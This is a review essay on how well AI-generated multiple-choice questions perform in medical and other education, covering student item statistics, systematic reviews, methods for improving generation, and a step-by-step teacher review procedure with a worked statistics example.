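Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, had ChatGPT-4o write 20 neurophysiology questions for medical students in Bonn. A neurophysiologist checked them for accuracy and approved all 20 without changes. A faculty member wrote 20 more on the same topics, and 145 second-year students answered both sets. They got 77 percent of ChatGPT's questions right and 48 percent of the faculty member's. The neurophysiologist had not been asked to judge difficulty, and an accuracy check would not have revealed the gap.

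Experts have limited success predicting difficulty. Hamamoto, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Relationships between Bloom’s taxonomy, judges’ estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*, had a panel sort 119 human-written medical questions into easy, medium and difficult before 771 final-year students in Brazil answered them. The panel was right about 65 questions, or 55 percent. But 79 of the questions proved easy, so a panel that called every question easy would have been right 66 percent of the time. (The paper reports 82 medium questions, but the total allows only 39.) Still, the panel's judgments were somewhat informative, since students got 28 percent of the answers wrong on questions the panel thought easy and 49 percent wrong on those it thought difficult.

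Students' answers don't reveal every flaw in a question, either. A question with a false statement in its stem can have excellent statistics, because students can ignore the statement and still work out the answer. The statistics also depend on who takes the test. Iñarrairaegui, Fernández-Ros and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the quality of multiple-choice questions*, point out that an average question may be very easy for strong students and so do little to distinguish between them.

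Students' opinions of questions are weaker evidence than their answers. In the Bonn test, Laupichler and colleagues labelled one block of questions as ChatGPT's and the other as a teacher's, although each block was an even mix of the two. Students gave lower ratings to the wording of questions labelled as ChatGPT's, whoever had written them. A survey that tells students which questions are AI-generated therefore partly measures what they think of AI.

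### Generated and human questions in the same test

Three other studies tested medical students on both kinds of question. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* gave a practice test to fourth-year students in Australia. Ahmed, Kerr and O’Malley (2025), in *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions*, gave practice tests to first- and second-year students in Scotland. Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology*, used a regular exam in Würzburg.

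| Test | Model | Students | Questions, AI / human | Answered correctly, AI / human | Mean discrimination, AI / human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paediatrics | Copilot (based on GPT-4) | 159 | 25 / 25 | 66% / 59% | 0.19 / 0.29 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-4 | 142 | 50 / 50 | 70% / 64% | 0.24 / 0.28 |
| Hölzing and colleagues | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 157 | 15 / 14 | 79% / 81% | 0.08 / 0.09 |
| Laupichler and colleagues | GPT-4o | 145 | 20 / 20 | 77% / 48% | 0.29 / 0.30 |

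The Bonn discrimination figures are point-biserial correlations, so they are not directly comparable with the others. But within each test, the generated questions had the lower mean discrimination. The difference was statistically significant only in paediatrics.

In paediatrics, 14 of the 25 generated questions had discrimination values below 0.20, the minimum the researchers considered acceptable, compared with six of the 25 human-written ones. (The paper's text gives 26 percent for the human-written questions, but its table gives 24 percent, which matches six of 25.) Three generated questions had negative values, although a consultant paediatrician had approved their answers. A few bad questions explain little of the gap in mean discrimination. Dropping the five weakest from each set would narrow it only from 0.10 to 0.08, with means of about 0.26 for the generated questions and 0.34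 for the human-written ones.

The researchers gave Copilot a one-sentence request for questions on common paediatric topics, with no reference material, and changed only spelling, grammar and the order of the options. An examiner had picked the 25 questions from 120 for accuracy and range of topics. The human questions came from one experienced consultant, so the result compares an early 2024 model given little prompting with a good question writer. The students took the test online and unsupervised, so some may have looked up answers.

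Ahmed and colleagues found no significant difference in either measure and concluded that generated questions perform no differently from human ones once staff have checked them. Faculty had already rejected 31 percent of GPT-4's 220 drafts. Even after that screening, fewer of the generated questions scored highly. Almost equal numbers exceeded 0.20 (32 generated and 33 human), but only 12 generated questions exceeded 0.30, compared with 24 human ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 80 tries. The researchers say that an exam that counts towards grades would normally require 0.30, so by their standard the human set had twice as many suitable questions.

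The individual values are imprecise. Ahmed and colleagues compared the top and bottom 27 percent of students, or about 16 students per group in the smaller year, so one student's answer can move a question's index by 0.06.

### Was the anaesthesiology model fine-tuned?

Hölzing and colleagues report that a fine-tuned model matched experienced faculty. Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, which changes its internal numbers. "Custom GPT" is OpenAI's name for a chatbot that someone has set up with instructions and reference files, without changing the underlying model.

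The paper's abstract refers to a custom model based on GPT-4, but its methods section describes GPT-3.5-Turbo trained on several hundred pairs of prompts and responses drawn from lecture slides, past exam questions and other course material. These accounts can't both be right. The methods section is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and describes actual fine-tuning, but a teacher could not repeat the work without knowing which model the researchers used.

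The match with faculty questions also means less than it seems to, because neither set separated strong students from weak ones. Nine of the 14 faculty questions and six of the 15 generated ones were so easy that more than 90 percent of students got them right. Very easy questions can't discriminate well. If 95 of 100 students get a question right, its discrimination index is at most 5 / 27 = 0.19, which happens when all five who miss it are among the 27 lowest scorers.

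The researchers also dropped a faculty question with an index of −0.22 but kept three generated questions with negative values. Restoring the dropped question lowers the faculty mean from 0.09 to about 0.07, just below the generated questions' 0.08. The difference is trivial either way. With so few questions, the test could reliably have detected only a gap of about 0.10 or more, which is larger than either mean.

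### Easier, and usually a little less discriminating

The Bonn result is harder to dismiss. Laupichler and colleagues expected generated questions to discriminate less, because in an earlier test at the same school, discrimination was 0.24 for ChatGPT-3.5's questions and 0.36 for human ones. But GPT-4o's questions separated students about as well as the faculty member's, though they were far easier. One person wrote all the human questions, and students got them wrong more than half the time, so the difference in difficulty may reflect that writer as much as ChatGPT.

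*Quality of AI vs human-generated single best answer questions* (Shabbir, Bandy and colleagues, 2026) pooled four comparisons published by April 2025: the earlier Bonn test, the Scottish one, the Hong Kong exam that Law and colleagues studied, and a physiology test in India. In all four, the generated questions were easier, by 6 to 13 percentage points, and had lower discrimination, by 0.04 to 0.15. Both pooled differences were statistically significant, though the size of the differences varied a lot between tests.

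Shabbir and colleagues also combined the difficulty index and discrimination and found no overall difference. That result is meaningless because generated questions scored higher on the difficulty index, meaning they were easier, and lower on discrimination, so the two differences cancelled out.

Smaller tests mostly fit this pattern but add little to it. In *AI in radiography education* (2025), 56 first-year students in Turkey took two 30-question exams, one written by ChatGPT-4o and one by a faculty member. Twenty-two of ChatGPT's questions discriminated acceptably, compared with 26 of the faculty member's. The two exams were about equally hard, and students' scores on them correlated at 0.63, so they ranked students in a broadly similar order. *Human Expertise Outperforms Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education Assessments* reports poor discrimination for nine of 25 generated questions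 and five of 25 human ones, with a p-value of 0.008. The paper calculated this value by treating percentages as counts, as it did for its distractor results. The real counts give a p-value of about 0.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Generated questions are not always easier than human-written ones. In *Can students identify AI?*, fifth-year medical students in Germany answered generated questions and questions from the national licensing exam. The median difficulty index, where a higher value means an easier question, was 0.76 for the generated questions and 0.93 for the official ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Faculty-written exams can also be easy. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* (Rush, Rankin and White, 2016) found that veterinary students answered 83 percent correctly on average across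 1,925 faculty-written questions.

### Outside the health professions

The best-designed comparison outside medicine found that generated questions were harder than the instructor's. Witsken, Crk and Gultepe (2025), in *LLMs in the Classroom*, studied a third-year operating systems course with 25 students. ChatGPT wrote a counterpart on the same topic for 24 of the instructor's 32 quiz and exam questions, and software randomly gave each student one version or the other. Students scored 74 percent on ChatGPT's questions and 83 percent on the instructor's.

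The instructor had checked every generated question twice. The first check covered clarity, unintended clues and whether the question tested the same skill as the original. In the second, the instructor solved the question and judged whether it took similar effort to the original and whether the wrong options matched plausible mistakes. One question about reading a file from disk looked fine until the instructor tried to solve it and found necessary assumptions missing. Five of the instructor's questions never got an acceptable counterpart, even after many attempts.

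Witsken and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's questions were harder or that students were used to the instructor's style. The comparison may also be uneven. It includes 459 answers to the instructor's questions and only 255 to ChatGPT's, which is roughly what one would expect if it counted the eight instructor questions that had no ChatGPT counterpart. If those eight were easy, they would explain part of the gap. The comparison also treats the answers as independent, although they came from only 25 students who each answered many questions.

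Results for Portuguese reading tests were closer to the medical ones. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) reports no significant difference in difficulty or discrimination between generated and human-written questions, though the human-written ones were slightly harder and more discriminating, and had distractors that students chose more often. *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026) describes an earlier study in which teachers first screened the problems. Students did about as well on the generated mathematics problems as on human-written ones, and preferred the generated ones.

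Together, these results make it unlikely that generated questions are inherently easier. Witsken and colleagues asked for a question on a specific skill and rejected any that took less effort than the original, while the Copilot prompts specified only a broad topic and a year of study.

### What the reviews can establish

*The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from health education, found in a search that ended in November 2024. It used a network meta-analysis, which compares several options at once and can compare two that no study tested against each other, as long as both were compared with a third.

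Experts rated GPT-4's questions almost the same as human ones. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 scored 0.13 lower on relevance, 0.03 lower on clarity and 0.10 lower on distractor quality, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Llama 2 did worse than human writers on all three. But only two studies contributed to each comparison, and the reviewers rated the certainty of every result as very low.

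Of the 15 studies, eight gave the questions to students and only five compared models with people. None compared GPT-4 with human writers using students' answers. GPT-3.5's questions were on average 6 percentage points easier for students than human-written ones, but this estimate is too imprecise to use, with a plausible range from 8 points harder to 20 points easier.

Experts rated GPT-4's distractors nearly as good as human ones, but in the paediatrics test, Copilot wrote more distractors that hardly any students chose than the consultant did. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove the experts wrong. But an expert who calls a distractor plausible is only predicting that some students will choose it, which is why the missing student data matter.

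*Validity of AI-generated multiple-choice questions in medical education* (Kıyak, Kaya and Emekli, 2026) reviewed 71 studies from 24 countries, found in a search up to February 2026. It sorted the evidence using the psychologist Samuel Messick's framework of five sources of evidence that a test measures what it should.

| Source of evidence | What it asks | Studies reporting it, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
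| Content | Do the questions cover the right material accurately? | 71 |
| Relations to other variables | Do scores agree with other measures of the same ability? | 40 |
| Response process | Do students understand the questions and think in the intended way? | 35 |
| Internal structure | Do the questions discriminate, and are the scores consistent? | 31 |
| Consequences | What happens to students and teaching when the test is used? | 25 |

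Every study that Kıyak and colleagues reviewed had evidence about content, mostly from experts. Fewer than half reported evidence about internal structure, which includes item statistics. Among the studies that reported these statistics, the median difficulty index was 0.67 and the median discrimination index was 0.28. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that models are useful for drafting questions, but that the evidence does not support unsupervised use in exams that count towards grades.

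For Bloom's levels, the most important gap is in evidence on response process. A question belongs at Analyze only if students have to analyse something to answer it, and a high score or a good discrimination index can't confirm that. Asking students to think aloud as they answer could. The response process category also covers simpler checks, such as whether students understood the wording, so the 35 studies in it didn't necessarily all examine students' reasoning.

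Another limitation, which Kıyak and colleagues note, is that most of the studies tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o and few examined newer models. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o in Bonn suggests that current models may write more discriminating questions, but questions from the strongest models of late 2026 have hardly been tested on students.

### Does the intended level predict the statistics?

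In quizzes that An and Wang gave with small 2026 models, the model's labels were almost unrelated to how many students got a question wrong. Across 7,888 answers to 311 questions, the rank correlation with the share of students who answered incorrectly was 0.02 for the Bloom's label and 0.06 for the difficulty label. Teachers could use exam results to check whether a model had hit its target level if higher-level questions were reliably harder or more discriminating, but these quizzes don't show that they are.

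The difficulty labels instead reflected how the questions looked, with "hard" questions having longer stems and options and more often containing numbers. Students found questions with longer options slightly easier, if anything (a correlation of −0.18). But each question had only about 25 answers, and many questions were answered correctly by everyone, so there could be a real link that these data don't show.

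Hamamoto and colleagues had more students and a wider range of difficulty. Two experts sorted their 119 human-written questions into three groups.

| Level | Answered correctly | Mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Remember and Understand | 71% | 0.28 |
| Apply and Analyze | 66% | 0.31 |
| Evaluate and Create | 64% | 0.35 |

The link between Bloom level and difficulty was weak and not quite statistically significant (a rank correlation of 0.17). The link with discrimination was clearer but still modest, at 0.25, which means that level accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the rankings. Higher-level questions may discriminate better because strong and weak students are about equally likely to have forgotten an isolated fact, while a question that draws on several ideas favours those who understand the subject. That explanation is untested, and Hamamoto and colleagues cite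 another study that found no link between level and either measure.

*Development and Test-Item Analysis of a Freely Available 1900-Item Question Bank*, which covers a larger set of questions, all in rheumatology, shows a stronger pattern. It reports a mean difficulty index of 0.68 for Knowledge, 0.72 for Comprehension and 0.41 for Evaluation. Mean discrimination ranged from 0.22 for Knowledge to a high of 0.55. However, the standard deviation printed for Comprehension, 0.481, is larger than is possible for an index between 0 and 1 with that mean, so at least one of those two figures is wrong and the others should be treated with caution.

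Other evidence also suggests that difficulty and discrimination need separate checks. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) points out that a question can look complex without separating readers of different ability. Research on generated questions still lacks a test in which teachers confirm each question's Bloom level before students answer it. Hölzing and colleagues, for example, aligned their training material with Bloom's taxonomy but never measured the level of the questions students received.

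### Do students learn from generated questions?

Practice questions need to help students remember and understand the material, which they can do even if they rank students poorly. In *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*, An, Acharya and colleagues (2025) tested generated practice questions with about 60 students in two data science courses. In one week, students answered multiple-choice questions every 10 to 15 minutes during lectures and got immediate feedback. In a later week, they had no practice questions. On quizzes given the following week, students averaged 89 percent after the week with practice and 73 percent after the week without it.

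The practice may not explain all of the 16-point gap. Both courses had the practice week first, and the two quizzes covered different material, so the later topics may have been harder. A fairer design would have put the practice week second in one of the courses. The instructor also checked the questions, most of which came from Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash, before using them.

*A Pilot Test to Assess the Effectiveness of AI-Generated Practice Quizzes* compared two sections of 32 students that had done about equally well on a pre-test. The section with generated quizzes averaged 86 percent on the next exam, and the section without them averaged 82 percent. The gain is smaller, but the comparison is better because both sections took the same exam.

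Both studies compared generated questions with no practice questions. Recalling material is known to strengthen memory of it, so the gains show that generated questions are good enough to provide that benefit. The gains don't show whether a teacher's questions would have worked better, or whether students would have learned more from Analyze questions than from Remember questions.

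## Can source texts, fine-tuning or automatic revision close the gap?

Teachers and developers try to improve generated questions by giving the model course material, by training it on questions labelled by Bloom level, or by having a second model criticise each draft. Course material probably reduces factual errors. The evidence that any of these methods makes more questions match their target level is much weaker, partly because many researchers use a language model to judge the results.

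### Supplying course material

A teacher can paste a short text into the prompt, but a whole course usually needs retrieval-augmented generation. The software splits the textbook into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the teacher's request in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's.

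Recent models rarely get the answer wrong when they write from a short text. In *Cognitively Diverse Multiple-Choice Question Generation* (Tian, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, a 2025 model, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about 20 textbook passages of about 400 words each. Two experts accepted the answer key for all 200 questions and found only two with a distractor that was not clearly wrong. By comparison, 20 percent of ChatGPT's anatomy questions, written without a source, were inaccurate. The passages explain only part of the difference, because GPT-5 is a newer model and the subjects were different.

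*SoK* (2026), a survey of retrieval systems, gives reason not to rely completely on retrieval. It cites legal research tools that produced false information up to 33 percent of the time. A retrieved passage can be on topic and still lack the fact that a question needs.

One remedy is to refuse requests that the source texts don't cover well enough. In *TeachMateGPT*, Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for science teachers in Bangladesh. It lists the concepts in a request and calculates what share of them the retrieved passages cover. If the share is too low, the system writes nothing and asks for a more specific request. It refused 12.5 percent of test requests, but the researchers did not check whether those were the right ones to refuse.

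Questions written from a source could also tend to restate it. Tourigny, Acosta Simancas and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *A Rigorous Evaluation of Agentic Large Language Model Workflows*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, whole lecture transcripts from a third-year engineering course and asked for 25 multiple-choice questions at each Bloom's level. An automatic judge placed only 36 percent of the 150 questions at the target level and most of the rest below it.

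The judge's mistakes explain little of the shortfall. It chose the same level as the experts for 77.4 percent of 2,137 test questions, so even a perfect set of questions would score only about 77 percent. Correcting for these mistakes raises the score from 36 percent to roughly 40.

The study also measured how closely each question resembled some part of the transcript, but that measure favors questions that restate the lecture. A question that repeats a sentence from the lecture scores higher than one about five salaries the lecturer never mentioned, even though an Apply question needs a new example. Tests of whether the source supports every detail can have the same bias.

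The transcripts don't explain all the low-level questions, since the researchers had first tuned their prompts for recall questions, and the multiple-choice format can hardly test Create. Scaria and colleagues also got more questions at the target level in history, where they supplied passages, than in data science, where they did not.

The Bangladeshi system suggests that good instructions can offset some of the pull. Its "creative questions" start with a scenario, followed by four sub-questions that rise from knowledge to higher-order reasoning. Three teachers rated the realism of the scenarios 1.75 out of 5 with plain retrieval and 4.70 with the full system, which has separate prompts for each format. An automatic score for how well the textbook supports the output also rose, from 0.68 to 0.96. That score is hard to interpret because it falls to 0.79 without the final checker, even though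 the checker supposedly never changes a question.

Faria and colleagues did not have anyone judge the questions' levels, and they did not include a version without retrieval for comparison. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, in which one model writes questions on the same topics with and without a source, and teachers label the levels and count the errors.

### Training on questions labelled by level

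Fine-tuning starts with pairs of prompts and questions, where each prompt names a topic and a level. The model predicts each question one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training program calculates a penalty:

L = −Σ log P(next token | prompt, earlier tokens)

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the penalty, compared with only 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty, so the model learns to write questions like those in the training set. It also learns the labeller's idea of each level, including any mistakes.

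Duong-Trung, Wang and Kravčík (2024), in *BloomLLM*, found ChatGPT-4's Apply questions too simple and some of its Evaluate and Create questions impossible even for a PhD student, so they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,026 questions that lecturers had written on 29 machine-learning topics. The fine-tuning cost about $24 in computing, not counting the lecturers' time.

BloomLLM and ChatGPT-4 then each wrote three questions per level on four topics, and 46 master's students chose the sets they found meaningful. The paper's claim that BloomLLM outperformed ChatGPT-4 is based on these choices, and no expert judged whether the questions were at the requested levels. Both models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

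In *Cognitively Aligned Assessment Item Generation with Open-Source LLMs*, Badry, Medhat and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six small open models and report that 94.9 percent of outputs from the best one, Llama-3.2-3B (2024), were valid. An output counted as valid if it had a question mark and the grammatical form of a question, so "What is a median?" would pass even if the prompt had asked for a Create question. Llama's questions were of a suitable length 10.1 percent of the time. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 79 questions, of which 75 were valid and eight were a suitable length.

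In a separate evaluation, two human judges found that 72 percent of 80 generated questions fitted the requested level, with a kappa of 0.76. They knew which level the prompt had asked for, which makes agreement easier. The paper gives no result for the models before fine-tuning, so the 72 percent does not show that training helped. The paper also does not break the figure down by level.

The training labels are a further weakness. The questions came from LearningQ, a collection drawn from the teaching websites TED-Ed and Khan Academy. An earlier model, Qwen2.5-7B, assigned their levels. Two people checked 150 labels, but the published kappa of 0.79 measures their agreement with each other, not with the model. In the paper's example of a Create question, a learner asks for an explanation of marginal benefits with examples, which most teachers would call Understand.

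Even good labels may not transfer to another school. Faraji and colleagues found that classifiers trained on one group of teachers' labels did much worse on another group's, and a model trained to write questions could also learn one group's labeling habits.

### Drafting, criticising and revising

In the third remedy, automatic revision, one model drafts a question and a second model, or the same one in a different role, checks it against a list of requirements. The draft goes back with comments, and the cycle repeats until the draft passes or the system reaches a limit.

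The best evidence in its favour comes from Tian and colleagues. Their system uses GPT-5 to plan which ideas in a passage to test, then writes recall, inference and main-idea questions with separate prompts and sends weak ones back for revision. They compared 100 of its questions with 100 from a single GPT-5 prompt, using answers from 572 adults.

| Measure | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
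| Difficulty index | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Discrimination index | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Correlation with the rest of the reader's score | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plausible distractors (experts, out of 4) | 2.63 | 3.17 |
| Clear wording (experts, out of 4) | 3.39 | 3.02 |

The system's questions were harder and had better distractors, but the apparent gain in discrimination is uncertain. Each reader answered only 15 questions, and the total score used to rank readers included the question being tested. The correlation leaves that question out, and its gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. Some of the added difficulty may also come from less clear wording.

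The researchers also kept the single prompt basic to imitate a non-expert user. It defined the three types of question but gave no advice on writing distractors. The study therefore does not show that the system beats a good prompt. It also did not test Apply or Create.

When researchers measured level or difficulty, criticism alone helped little. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Framework For Math Problem Generation*, Karbasi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate how well school mathematics questions matched a requested difficulty, with easy questions testing recall and hard ones testing analysis. Questions from a single prompt without examples scored 4.41 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for questions revised after a critic's comments and 3.94 for questions from a group discussion among models.

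The scores rose to 4.88 and 4.96 only when another automatic check rated the questions against Bloom's levels and discarded poor matches, so the improvement came from selection. The researchers did not apply the same filter to the single prompt's questions, whose scores might have risen just as much.

In *THiNK* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), seven models, of which GPT-4o (2024) was the strongest, revised 120 flawed mathematics problems. Six GPT-4o critics each scored every problem out of 100 for one Bloom's level, and a seventh suggested improvements. Compared with the previous round, the average score rose by 28 points for Remember and by less than two for Understand, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. It fell by four for Apply, which also had the lowest final score, 71.

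The paper's main example shows how little a revision loop can add. The original problem says that 120 musicians take 40 minutes to play a symphony and asks how long 60 musicians would take. A single prompt produced a version with the right answer, 40 minutes. The loop's version has the same answer but tells students to assume "equal contribution", which wrongly suggests that the time should double.

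A critic can also correct only the flaws it checks for. In one case from the engineering course, the model had to write a comprehension question about RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. The critic flagged "consistently" and "always" in two distractors, because such words often give away a wrong option, and the revision removed them. But students could still answer the question by recalling one fact from the lecture, because the critic checked for item-writing flaws and not for the Bloom level.

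Tourigny and colleagues found that questions improved in one round of criticism and got worse in the next, perhaps because the critic invented faults in sound questions. Simply telling the model to fix any flaws worked better, and most of the benefit came in the first two rounds. Even then, only 54 percent of questions had fewer than two flaws. All 25 recall questions met that standard, so every failure was at a higher level.

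Automatic checkers also miss weak distractors. *CODE-GEN* (Duan, Nwanganga and Wang) used GPT-4.1 to write 288 programming questions from retrieved course examples and GPT-5-mini to check them (both 2025 models). Six experts then reviewed the checker's verdicts. They confirmed that 98.6 percent of the questions fitted the intended concept, but rejected the distractors in about 45 questions that the checker had approved. The checker correctly rejected at most 13 other sets, so it missed at least three quarters of the weak ones. One expert wanted distractors based on beginners' confusion between an item's position in a list and its value, which the checker had not suggested.

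### When the same judge shapes and scores the questions

If a system revises its questions until an automatic judge rates them at the target level, some will reach that level and others will only gain a word that the judge associates with it, such as "compare" for Analyze. Training a model on the judge's labels has the same effect. If the same judge, or one with similar biases, then scores the final questions, it will count those mistakes as successes.

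Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, tested a system that writes English questions for American schools. A model drafts each question and then criticizes it as a hostile reviewer, and a commercial automatic judge scores the results. The system turned the judge's feedback into 44,844 corrections for later prompts. In the final run, Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, wrote 9,074 questions, and the same judge passed 97.8 percent of them.

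The researchers then asked three models from other companies to judge a sample. On multiple-choice questions, all three accepted at least 96 percent. On fill-in-the-blank questions, Qwen3-235B accepted 99 percent, the original judge 96 percent, GPT-5.1 87 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67 percent. The two stricter judges most often flagged answer keys that left out acceptable answers.

The three new judges agreed only weakly with the original judge on individual questions, with a kappa of about 0.13. Kappa is low partly because nearly every question passed, which can lower it even when judges mostly agree (the kappa paradox). But the new judges did not agree with each other much better, so replacing one automatic judge with another does not settle which questions are good.

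The table shows where the same problem could arise in the other studies.

| Study | What shaped the questions | Who scored them |
|---|---|---|
| Duong-Trung and colleagues | Lecturers' own questions | Students, by preference |
| Badry and colleagues | Levels assigned by Qwen2.5-7B | Two people, for level |
| Tian and colleagues | GPT-5 critic | Readers' answers and two experts |
| Tourigny and colleagues | Gemini's revisions | Gemini models |
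| Karbasi and colleagues | Model critics and an automatic Bloom's filter | GPT-4 |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o critics | The same GPT-4o critics |
| Chen, Lin and colleagues | Feedback from a commercial judge | The same judge |

In the study by Badry and colleagues, people made the final judgment of Bloom level, so the evaluation is not fully circular, although the training labels were automatic. The scores from Yu and colleagues are the most vulnerable to circularity because GPT-4o criticised the revisions and scored them, was one of the models doing the revising, and had written 100 of the 120 flawed problems.

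Blind review by teachers or other experts avoids this circularity. *VeriMath* (2026) describes a system for Vietnamese Grade 12 mathematics that draws on 4,555 questions annotated by teachers. The system accepts a draft only after it passes repeated checks, and uses failed checks to repair it. Experts who reviewed the results blind rated them highly for correctness and fit with the curriculum, but judged the question fully ready to use in only about 56 percent of reviews.

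## What does an educator's review catch, and what does it miss?

Someone who knows the class has to approve a generated question before students see it, because four decisions depend on facts that a prompt rarely contains:

- Is the key right, and is it the only right option? Courses simplify and local rules differ, so an option that is wrong elsewhere can be correct by what this class has learned.
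- Has the class met the example before?
- Does the level suit the purpose? A check on vocabulary needs Remember questions, while a check on whether students can choose a method needs Apply.
- Do the wrong options come from mistakes that these students make?

A teacher can put some of this information into the prompt, but the model may not use it. For example, some of the design problems it wrote repeated students' own projects.

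### A review procedure

A teacher can take the four decisions in this order:

1. Answer the question without looking at the key. Then argue for each of the other options as a good student would.
2. Look for the same task in the slides, worksheets and homework that the class has had.
3. Ignore the question's verb and write down what a student has to do to reach the answer. Compare that with what the question is for.
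4. Name the mistake that leads to each wrong option. Replace or delete any option that has none.
5. If any step changed the question, start again at step 1.

Step 2 comes before step 3 because a familiar example lowers a question's Bloom level. Step 5 is included because a new number or a reworded stem can make a second option correct. No experiment has tested the whole procedure, but each step targets a fault that researchers have found in generated questions.

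### One flawed Apply question

Suppose a class has learned the mean and the median, and last week worked through a list of house prices that included one mansion. The teacher wants to know whether students can choose the right statistic, asks for an Apply question, and gets this invented draft:

- Stem: Six flats rent for 700, 720, 740, 760, 780 and 2,300 pounds a month. What is the typical rent?
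- Key: 750
- Distractors: 740, 1,000, 6,000

At step 1 the answer key is correct, because the median lies halfway between 740 and 760. But a student who leaves out the most expensive flat and averages the other five gets 3,700 / 5 = 740. The word "typical" allows either method, so the question has two defensible answers.

At step 2 the teacher remembers the mansion exercise, which taught the class to use the median when one value is extreme. Students can reuse that rule here without thinking about the rents. So at step 3 only a routine calculation remains, which won't show whether they can choose a statistic.

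Step 4 yields one good distractor, the mean of 1,000 (6,000 / 6), which students do confuse with the median. But 6,000 is the total, and hardly anyone would mistake it for the rent of one flat. The list is also already in order, so the question can't show which students forget to sort.

Changing what the answer is for repairs most of this:

- Stem: Six flats rent for 720, 700, 780, 2,300, 740 and 760 pounds a month. The owner wants to charge all six tenants the same rent without changing the total. What should the rent be?
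- Key: 1,000
- Distractors: 740, 750, 1,540

In step 1, only 1,000 brings in the same 6,000 pounds. The situation looks like last week's but needs the other statistic, so students have to choose. Those who apply last week's rule automatically will pick 750, and those who drop the extreme value out of habit will pick 740. Those who look for a median without sorting will pick 1,540, halfway between 780 and 2,300.

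The teacher still has to check that the class makes these mistakes, for example against marked homework or examiners' notes on past papers. In Tes' *How I use AI to build better assessments* (2026), a maths teacher recommends AI for the time-consuming work of finding them.

### What teachers do with drafts

Teachers like having drafts sorted by level. Elkins, Kochmar and colleagues (2024), in *How Teachers Can Use Large Language Models and Bloom's Taxonomy*, asked 24 teachers and tutors, half in biology and half in machine learning, to write reading quizzes of five to ten questions about Wikipedia passages. Each wrote three quizzes, on different passages and in random order:

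- one by hand
- one with a list of questions that GPT-3.5 wrote when the prompt simply asked for six questions per paragraph
- one with a list that GPT-3.5 wrote for the six Bloom's levels, from a prompt that also contained five sets of examples

Teachers could copy, edit or ignore the generated questions. In both subjects, they strongly preferred the questions generated for specific Bloom levels. They copied more of these unchanged than of the questions generated without levels, and wrote fewer of their own when given these. One teacher said of the Create questions, "I wouldn't have come up with most of these myself." The levels may not be the only reason for these results, because only the prompt that specified them contained examples.

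Eight other teachers then rated the quizzes without knowing which ones included generated questions, and found no notable difference in quality. In every type of quiz, between 8 and 12 percent of the questions had no answer in the passage, and between 8 and 14 percent were unclear or ungrammatical. Teachers therefore let through about as many faults in generated questions as they made in their own.

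The quizzes built from questions generated by level covered more of the passage than the handwritten quizzes. But one researcher measured all the coverage, and the method counted open-ended questions as covering more of the text, which favours higher-level questions.

The experiment tested only part of what a reviewer has to decide. Nobody rated the questions' Bloom levels or gave the quizzes to students. The teachers were also not writing for a particular class, so they could not consider whether students had seen an example before or which mistakes those students tended to make.

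### Is reviewing cheaper than writing?

The teachers in that experiment took about as long with drafts as without them, probably because they had to read a list of about 30 questions to fill a quiz of seven or eight. Short questions about a passage also don't take long to write from scratch.

The case for drafting with AI is stronger when questions are slow to write. For the Hong Kong exam, ChatGPT saved about three quarters of the person-hours, almost all of them on writing. This saving shrinks if reviewers miss faults, as they did in the pharmacy courses.

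A teacher can save time by asking for few drafts and for questions that take long to write, such as clinical cases with four distractors. Shortening the review would save more time, but studies of edited questions suggest that some faults remain even after a careful review.

### Edited drafts in front of trainee doctors

The clearest evidence comes from *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*. ChatGPT-5.1 drafted 30 questions for doctors in Singapore preparing for a national family medicine exam. Educators edited each draft for clinical accuracy, fit with local guidelines, wording and a single best answer, then checked the set again before use. Clinician-educators wrote another 30 questions on the same topics. Then 73 trainees answered all 60 without knowing which ones ChatGPT had drafted.

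| Measure | Edited ChatGPT drafts | Educators' own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, out of 30 | 19.1 | 21.1 |
| Mean difficulty index | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Questions of acceptable difficulty | 18 | 13 |
| Mean discrimination (point-biserial) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Questions with discrimination of 0.30 or more | 2 | 4 |
| Questions with negative discrimination | 6 | 3 |
| Questions with one or two distractors that stronger trainees favoured | 14 | 9 |
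| Reliability, from 0 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

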